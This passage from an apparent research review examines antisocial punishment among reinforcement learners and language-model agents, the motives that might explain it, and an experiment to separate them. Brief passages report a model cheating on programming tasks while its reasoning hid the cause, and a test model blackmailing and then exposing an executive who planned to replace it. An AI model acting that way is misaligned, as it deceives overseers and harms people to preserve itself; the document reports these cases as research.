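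Two other changes reduced income less. When agents learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, groups still earned more than those without a classifier, but less than those with the public record. When both α and β were 0.9, so that the extra apple gained from an unpopular hit could make up for what the shooter lost by it, income fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

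### Rules against harmless acts

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have to learn what the group disapproves of. In a related experiment, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the game's rules specify it. Agents gather berries of 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. A healthy agent gets 4 points per berry. Starting a hundred steps after it eats a poisonous berry, it gets only 1 point for each further berry, and the delay makes it hard to learn which berry was responsible.

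In some populations, the environment marks any agent that eats the poisonous berry, so that the other agents see it in a different colour. In other populations, the environment also marks agents that eat one harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule". Agents don't have to learn what counts as an offence, but they must learn how the mark relates to their own reward.

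| Target of a hit | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

These agents count only their own points, so they have a reason to hit marked agents and none to hit unmarked ones.

Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally started avoiding the taboo berries. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison.

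Agents trained with the added silly rule ate fewer taboo berries late in training than agents trained under the single rule, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. The groups also earned more, but only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the advantage was statistically significant in the third and fourth.

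They argue that the harmless taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate, and once punishment is quick and reliable, agents can more easily learn what to avoid. In an expanded manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), they found that populations that punished more in early training later spent less time poisoned. The correlation was −0.79 with the poison rule alone and −0.50 with both rules, though the second fell just short of significance. They saw the same pattern when they placed single agents in an otherwise empty room with one marked agent or one berry. The final version appeared as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

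The idea comes from a formal model in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). They define an important rule as one that directly benefits others when somebody follows it, and a silly rule as one that doesn't. Some members of a group always punish violations and others never do, and members leave if they come to believe that punishers are too rare. Silly rules give members more chances to learn how common punishers are. In simulations, groups with many silly rules that put little burden on members were more likely to survive when members wrongly doubted that there were enough punishers, and broke up faster when punishers really had become scarce.

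No agent in these studies is punished for contributing to a public good. Berries are plentiful in Köster and colleagues' game, so an agent that eats the harmless taboo berry neither helps nor hurts the others. The experiment shows that agents will learn to punish a harmless act if the environment rewards them for it, but the learning method doesn't require the act to be harmless. Köster and colleagues didn't test punishing helpful acts, but if the environment marked agents for cleaning the river in Cleanup and gave 15 points for each hit, agents would probably learn to hit cleaners, at least until they lost more from the shortage of apples than they gained from the hits.

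One of their results comes closer to the punishment of blameless agents. Some populations with only the poison rule learned to spare unmarked agents but later went back to hitting them often. Populations with both rules didn't. Each of these hits loses the shooter 20 points, so the agents probably didn't learn to prefer them, and Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in this kind of training.

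The 2018 paper gives an example closer to the minority planter's situation. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men make arrows of a customary length with dark feathers. Ethnographers described one man who made much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, although he too was making arrows.

### Language models that learn from sanctions

Language models could copy a group's punishments by reading about them, without any special reward for doing so. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as information that changes how everyone who hears of it is likely to act, not only its target. On this view, a model that reads about the group fining its most generous member might give less itself, and might join in the next fine.

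There is some evidence that language-model agents conform in this way, but it concerns sharing, not punishment. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gave agents scripted histories of how groups had treated their own members and outsiders. After a history of equal treatment, the agents showed little or no favouritism. After a history of groups favouring outsiders, every model favoured outsiders too. A similar experiment could test punishment by showing agents a group that fines either its highest or its lowest contributors, then asking them to choose whom to fine.

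*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer an unknown norm from public sanctions. A newcomer joins five to nine scripted agents in a small grid world, such as a café or a shop. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a ban on a certain door, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to complete new tasks without violating it.

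In the layouts where they had learned, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than obeying it.

The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. This is a poor basis for copying a group's punishments, since the Classifier Norm Model depends on everyone's record, including the times when nobody was punished.

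In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and revised it only after it was sanctioned itself. The mistake harmed no one because newcomers in this test can't punish. An agent with the same belief and the ability to punish could have fined others for moves the community allowed. Because the norms are arbitrary, those fines would have punished harmless behaviour rather than cooperation. To test whether newcomers punish cooperators, the experimenters would also have to add a common good and make contributing to it one of the acts a newcomer could misjudge.

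## Do revenge, pre-emptive retaliation, spite and do-gooder derogation describe these agents?

An experimenter can see an agent's whole prompt or observation, and so can rule out any motive for punishing a generous player that depends on information the agent lacked. For example, an agent that never learned it had lost tokens can't have been avenging the loss. With a human punisher, the experimenter has to guess what the person had noticed.

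### What each motive requires

| Motive | What the agent needs to know | What would set it apart | Evidence for | Evidence against, or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | That it lost tokens to punishment, and who probably took them | Punishment follows the suspected punisher, whether that player gave much or little | Some GPT-4 agents punished a player who had punished a cheat | Retaliation correlations near zero for Qwen agents, which had no record of their losses |
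| Pre-emptive retaliation | That somebody is likely to punish it, and that striking first could prevent this | Punishment stops when nobody can punish later, or when targets can't tell who punished them | A Mixtral agent expected retaliation, but this made it hold back | No study described so far varied the threat |
| Spite | What everyone has earned, and how much each token of punishment removes | Punishment rises with the damage per token and with rewards for rank | Agents without rules punished each other in a game that eliminated the poorest player | DeepSeek-V3 never punished an equal split, although this would have put it ahead |
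| Do-gooder derogation | Its own contribution and the others', and that the others chose theirs | Punishment falls on top contributors at any price, and weakens when contributions can't be compared | Positive targeting slopes at three Qwen sizes | A negative slope at 32B, and simpler explanations for the positive ones |

Revenge usually means retaliating for one's own loss, but the GPT-4 agents in Horiguchi and colleagues' cheating game retaliated on another agent's behalf. The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game are better candidates for revenge because they knew how much punishment they had received, but the paper doesn't relate that amount to the punishment they dealt.

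Punishment is anonymous in both Teo's game and the human original, so pre-emptive retaliation makes little sense in either. A positive slope in Teo's game is therefore poor evidence that the agent was trying to protect itself.

The standard four-player game is also a weak test for spite. Punishment at the usual price gains ground on the target, but a spiteful player may care about its lead over the whole group. If each token spent removes *f* tokens and there are *m* other players,

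change in lead over the others' average = *f*/*m* − 1

When *f* and *m* are both 3, as in the game that Teo copied, the change is zero. With all seven of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents in the sanctioning group, it is −0.5. In Falk and colleagues' three-person experiment, where defectors seemed spiteful, it was about +0.67 for punishing a cooperator. An agent that doesn't punish in the larger games might therefore still be spiteful, because it would have a reason to punish there only if it wanted to beat one particular rival.

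A reinforcement learner's design partly determines which of these descriptions can apply. Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishing networks, for example, had no record of earlier punishment, so they could not have been taking revenge for it. A designer can, however, write spite into the reward. A learner rewarded for its lead over a rival is spiteful in about as literal a sense as software can be. But a selfish learner that uses its beam to remove a rival and reach the rival's apples behaves much the same way, so an observer can't tell from the use of the beam which reward the learner has.

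### Causes that involve none of the four motives

Several ordinary processes can also put punishment on high contributors.

| Cause | How it works | Expected targeting slope |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the agent's choices | The agent assigns points more or less at random | Near zero, though a count of antisocial acts may be high |
| Misreading | The agent takes the points for an award and gives most to the best contributor | Positive |
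| Echoed numbers | A large contribution in the prompt leads to a large number in the answer | Positive |
| Exploration | A learner tries out punishment to find out what it does | Near zero, with fewer hits as exploration declines |
| Conformity | The agent copies the punishments of its group | Same direction as the group's |
| Instruction | A role, rule or prompt names the target | Whatever the instruction implies |

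These causes can combine, as exploration and conformity may have done among Vinitsky and colleagues' learners. A language model might misread the points in the first round and then, if it sees its earlier answers, repeat them for consistency.

Only misreading and echoing produce a positive slope without influence from the group or the designer, so they are the main alternatives to do-gooder derogation as explanations of the Qwen results. All three predict that the largest contributor will get the most points.

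### Unpredictable fines and antisocial punishment

Even among people, antisocial punishment can rise without any obvious change in what the four motives respond to. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) ran an online public goods game with 320 participants in groups of four, over 20 rounds that counted. Each player got 10 coins a round, the pot doubled, and players could then spend up to 10 coins on reducing each other member's income. In the control groups, every coin spent removed 3. In the other groups, a random draw set the number removed per coin at between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6, depending on the condition. The average was 3 in every condition.

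| | Exact fines | Fines between 0 and 6 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Chance that a player punished somebody | 35% | 53% |
| Average spending on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Average spending on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Spending on antisocial punishment more than doubled, while total spending on punishment rose by less than 50 percent. Players also contributed less. In the control groups, 62 percent gave at least 8 of their 10 coins, compared with 31 percent under the noisiest fines.

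The average damage per coin was the same in all conditions, so on average noise gave a spiteful player no extra reason to punish. Players could also compare contributions equally well in every condition, so resentment of do-gooders should not have risen either. Revenge is harder to rule out. Salahshour and colleagues found that people punished more, both prosocially and antisocially, after receiving more punishment in the previous round, and there was more punishment in the noisy groups. But antisocial punishment still rose with noise after they controlled for punishment received and for the contributions of punisher and target.

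They suggest that unpredictable fines weaken the link between what people do and what happens to them, and that fines that seem undeserved can provoke anger and spite, but say they didn't design the experiment to find the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, two groups drawn from the same pool of people, presumably with the same mixture of motives, produced very different amounts of antisocial punishment. A difference of that size between two language models would therefore not show that one was more spiteful or vengeful.

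The regressions also show that, across all conditions, players who gave more received less punishment, even from punishers who had given less than them. Antisocial punishment can therefore double in a population that still punishes its most generous members less, so the targeting slope and the amount of antisocial punishment need to be reported separately.

The comparison with agents is limited because Salahshour and colleagues randomised how much damage a fine did, and their players knew this, whereas the randomness in a language model's choices or a learner's exploration is mainly in who gets fined. Random targeting by itself pulls the slope towards zero. It could still have an indirect effect like the one in the human experiment if agents react to fines unrelated to their own behaviour.

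### The reasons agents give for sanctions

Language models, unlike reinforcement learners, can state a reason for each move. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked for one with every move and had GPT-4o sort the answers into 15 categories, allowing more than one category per answer. The table shows the most common reasons for sanctioning decisions among the models they call "increasingly cooperative" (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B).

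| Reason | Share of explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fostering cooperation | 85.3% | 78.6–92.0 |
| Moral considerations | 35.2% | 27.0–44.0 |
| Control over the game or other players | 31.2% | 22.0–51.0 |
| Avoiding retaliation or punishment | 30.8% | 25.0–36.0 |
| Maximising payoff | 20.9% | 14.6–29.2 |

These figures cover rewards as well as punishments, so they don't establish that the agents punish for the good of the group. In all four models, rewards made up at least two thirds of the sanctions, and the response format asks for a single explanation for rewards and punishments together. In a sample record in the appendix, an agent explains that it punished a player who gave only 5 tokens and rewarded the highest contributor, both to encourage cooperation. That explanation counts as one cooperative argument, so the figures don't show how often agents justify punishment this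 way.

The scheme has no category for revenge, spite or do-gooder derogation, so the results could not report those motives separately. If an agent wrote "Agent 3 deserves this for what it took from me", that reason might fall under moral considerations or under psychological factors, a category for emotions such as frustration. The table of reasons for sanctions gives no figure for psychological factors. A wish to overtake a rival might count as payoff maximisation or as control.

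The category for avoiding retaliation covers any decision made for fear of future retaliation. It includes both sparing a player because they might hit back and punishing a player before they can strike, and only the second is pre-emptive retaliation. The 30.8 percent figure therefore shows that agents often wrote about retaliation, but not whether this made them punish more or less.

GPT-4o also both played the game and coded the explanations, so it classified some of its own. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that they validated the classification manually. Comparisons with the other three groups of models are less reliable, because the table gives all three identical figures for moral considerations (15.8 percent) and for avoiding retaliation (21.8 percent), which are probably pooled estimates rather than separate measurements.

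Recoding the logs would fix several of these problems. One could keep only the turns in which an agent punished and gave no rewards, record how much the target had contributed, and note any mention of an earlier loss, of being behind, or of someone else's generosity. If agents that punished high contributors rarely mentioned any of these three things, the four motives would at least be poor descriptions of what the agents write.

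### Do stated reasons match what drives the answers?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a question with a hint in the prompt that points to one answer. They check whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes one such study, in which hints frequently changed the models' answers but the written reasoning mentioned them in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

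More recent reviews report mixed evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but also work finding that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the answer right without it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One earlier study it describes found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

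Assigning 0 to 10 points to three players takes little reasoning. A model could choose the numbers first and then write a plausible reason, so punishment games are probably among the tasks where written reasons are less trustworthy. They might be more trustworthy in a repeated game where the agent has to calculate how its punishment affects later rounds.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to the concept "desperate", and strengthened it while the model worked on programming tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. The model cheated more often, but in some cases its reasoning still read as composed and methodical, with no trace of desperation. An agent's calm explanation that it is punishing someone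 "to encourage cooperation" could likewise leave out whatever led it to choose that target.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test that would suit these games. The experimenter changes the factor in the prompt that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if an agent writes that it punished member B because B had taken tokens from it, the experimenter reruns the prompt with C as the one who took the tokens. If the agent still punishes B, its stated reason was wrong. If it punishes C instead, the reason was at least a good summary of how the agent responds, which a transcript alone cannot establish.

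### The dispute over motive words

Some researchers would be willing to call an agent vengeful if it reliably behaved that way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews philosophical theories of belief and desire and concludes that language agents can have both under almost all of them. Under one of these theories, dispositionalism, an agent desires something if it tends to act in ways that would bring it about if the agent's beliefs were true. Narrower versions of this view don't require feelings, so an agent would be spiteful if, across a wide range of situations, it acted in ways that would leave others worse off than itself.

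Suppose that a small Qwen model mistakes punishment points for an award and gives most of them to the best contributor. Because the dispositional account includes a clause about beliefs, it implies that the model wants to reward that player and is mistaken about how. It also implies that an agent that understands the rule and gives out the same points wants to cause harm. The targeting slope is the same in both cases, so it can't establish a motive, even if motives are only dispositions.

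Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, judge whether language models have minds by their internal representations as well as their dispositions to act, and argue that the models meet key conditions that several theories set for representation. Anthropic researchers had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded which patterns of activity inside the model went with each emotion. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed what the model did. The researchers therefore argue that a word like "desperate" refers to something measurable, and that people who refuse to use such words are likely to miss important behaviour. They add that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

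One of their results may bear on revenge. In a test scenario, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. A moderate increase in the "anger" pattern made blackmail more frequent. A large increase led the model to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. This resembles the way vengeful punishers harm someone regardless of what they lose by it. But the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or writing at that moment, rather than a lasting mood. An agent would probably need the written record in its prompt to hold a grudge for ten rounds.

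Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, and their argument also counts against describing these agents as vengeful or spiteful. They compare the scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are making similar mistakes by relying on striking transcripts, omitting control conditions and describing the results in words like "pretending" and "willing".

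They also object that a language model has no single character to which a motive could belong. It can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he wants to hurt anyone. A prompt that begins "you lost 12 tokens because another player punished you" might simply lead the model to play a resentful player. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem, although it finds that treating models as having beliefs and desires is often useful for predicting them. This is harder than with people or animals, it argues, because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe and because models readily take a description as an invitation to role-play.

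The two camps differ less than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such words can be part of a reasonable description if experiments support what the words imply. Anthropic supports its use of "desperate" with that kind of experiment. A dispositional theory also requires a pattern that holds across many circumstances, which one prompt in one game can't establish.

By any of these standards, the evidence does not yet justify calling the agents in punishment games vengeful, spiteful or resentful of generosity. In most of the studies, the researchers didn't vary the one condition that would distinguish these motives. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against taking their agents' behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning. The term "antisocial punishment" is still usable because it describes only who is punished. Motive words would become useful if they let researchers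 predict what an agent will do when the cost of punishing, the history of play or the audience changes.

### An experiment that would separate the motives

For a language model, a single decision with scripted partners would be enough. The agent reads that it gave 10 tokens this round and that its three partners gave 4, 10 and 16. Everyone's running total is also in the prompt. The partner who gave 16 leads with 206 tokens, the agent has 200, and the other two have 194 each. The agent can then assign up to 10 points to each partner. Because the contributions never change, the targeting slope for one answer is simply

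slope = (points for the partner who gave 16 − points for the partner who gave 4) / 12

The experimenter varies four things:

- **History.** Nobody has punished the agent; or somebody took 12 tokens from it last round; or somebody has announced that they will take 12 tokens from it in one further punishment stage. In the first two versions, the agent knows that no further stage will follow.
- **Identifiability.** Either everyone learns who punishes or threatens whom, or nobody does. When identities are shown, the past or future punisher is the partner who gave 16.
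- **Cost ratio.** Each token the agent spends removes either 6 tokens or 1.
- **Goal.** The prompt states no goal, or tells the agent to maximise its own total, or tells it to finish with the highest total in the group.

At the 1:6 ratio, the agent can spend 2 tokens to reduce the leader from 206 to 194, which puts the agent in first place with 198. At 1:1, it stays 6 tokens behind the leader however much it spends. The usual 1:3 ratio would be less informative because punishment at that ratio doesn't improve the agent's position relative to the average of three partners.

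With no stated goal, each motive predicts these slopes:

| History | Identities | Revenge | Pre-emptive retaliation | Spite | Do-gooder derogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | hidden | 0 | 0 | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |
| No punishment | shown | 0 | 0 | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |
| Past punishment | hidden | + if the agent blames the top contributor, otherwise 0 | 0 | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |
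| Past punishment | shown | + | 0 | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |
| Announced punishment | hidden | 0 | 0 | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |
| Announced punishment | shown | 0 | + | + at 1:6, 0 at 1:1 | + |

A single sign in a column applies at both cost ratios, although an agent may buy fewer points when each point does less damage.

The other two goals mainly test whether the agent understands the game. An agent that obeys an instruction to maximise its own score, like the one in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, should assign no points. Its slope should therefore be zero in every cell, except possibly where it knows who has threatened it, because spending a few tokens on deterrence there could save it 12. If it punishes in the other cells, it has probably misunderstood the cost or is ignoring the instruction. An agent whose goal is to finish first has a reason to punish the leader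 at 1:6, whatever the history, so its slope should be positive in all six rows. At 1:1 it no longer has that reason, and any remaining slope should match the table.

So far, the top contributor is always the leader and the one who punishes or threatens. A mirrored version gives these roles to the partner who gave 4. Revenge, pre-emptive retaliation and spite depend on the role, so they should produce negative slopes wherever the table has a plus. Do-gooder derogation depends on the contribution, so its slopes should stay positive. For any cell, half the difference between the original and mirrored slopes measures the response to the role, and their average measures the response to the contribution. For example, if the slope is 0.4 in the original version and −0.2 in the mirrored one, the role accounts for 0.3 and the contribution for 0.1.

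An agent whose points depend on a partner's contribution could still be echoing numbers or misreading what the points do. Listing what each partner kept would test for echoing, and reversing the effect of the points would test for misreading. Another version could isolate generosity by telling the agent that a computer set all contributions at random. The numbers would be the same, but nobody would have chosen to be generous, and nobody would look stingy by comparison. Do-gooder derogation should then weaken, while an agent that echoes numbers should assign the same points as before.

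The design has 36 cells, or 72 with the mirrored version, and 200 answers in each of the 72 would take 14,400 short prompts. If the difference in points between the two partners typically varies by about 4 from one answer to the next, each slope would have a standard error of roughly 0.02. The answers would be independent, unlike those of agents that play ten rounds together. The experimenter should shuffle the partners' labels and order and repeat the experiment in several wordings, since small changes to a prompt can shift these models' contributions by several tokens.

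Reinforcement learners need a different procedure because a written instruction can't change their goal. The experimenter would have to train separate populations for each reward and cost ratio, then stop training and place each learner among scripted partners. Past interactions would affect only learners whose design lets them remember who punished them.

For language models, it would also be worth giving the agent different characters, such as a patient accountant or a hot-tempered gambler, and rerunning the conditions that include past punishment. If the slope stays positive for every character, "vengeful" is a fair description of how the model plays this game. If only the gambler retaliates, "vengeful" describes that character rather than the model.
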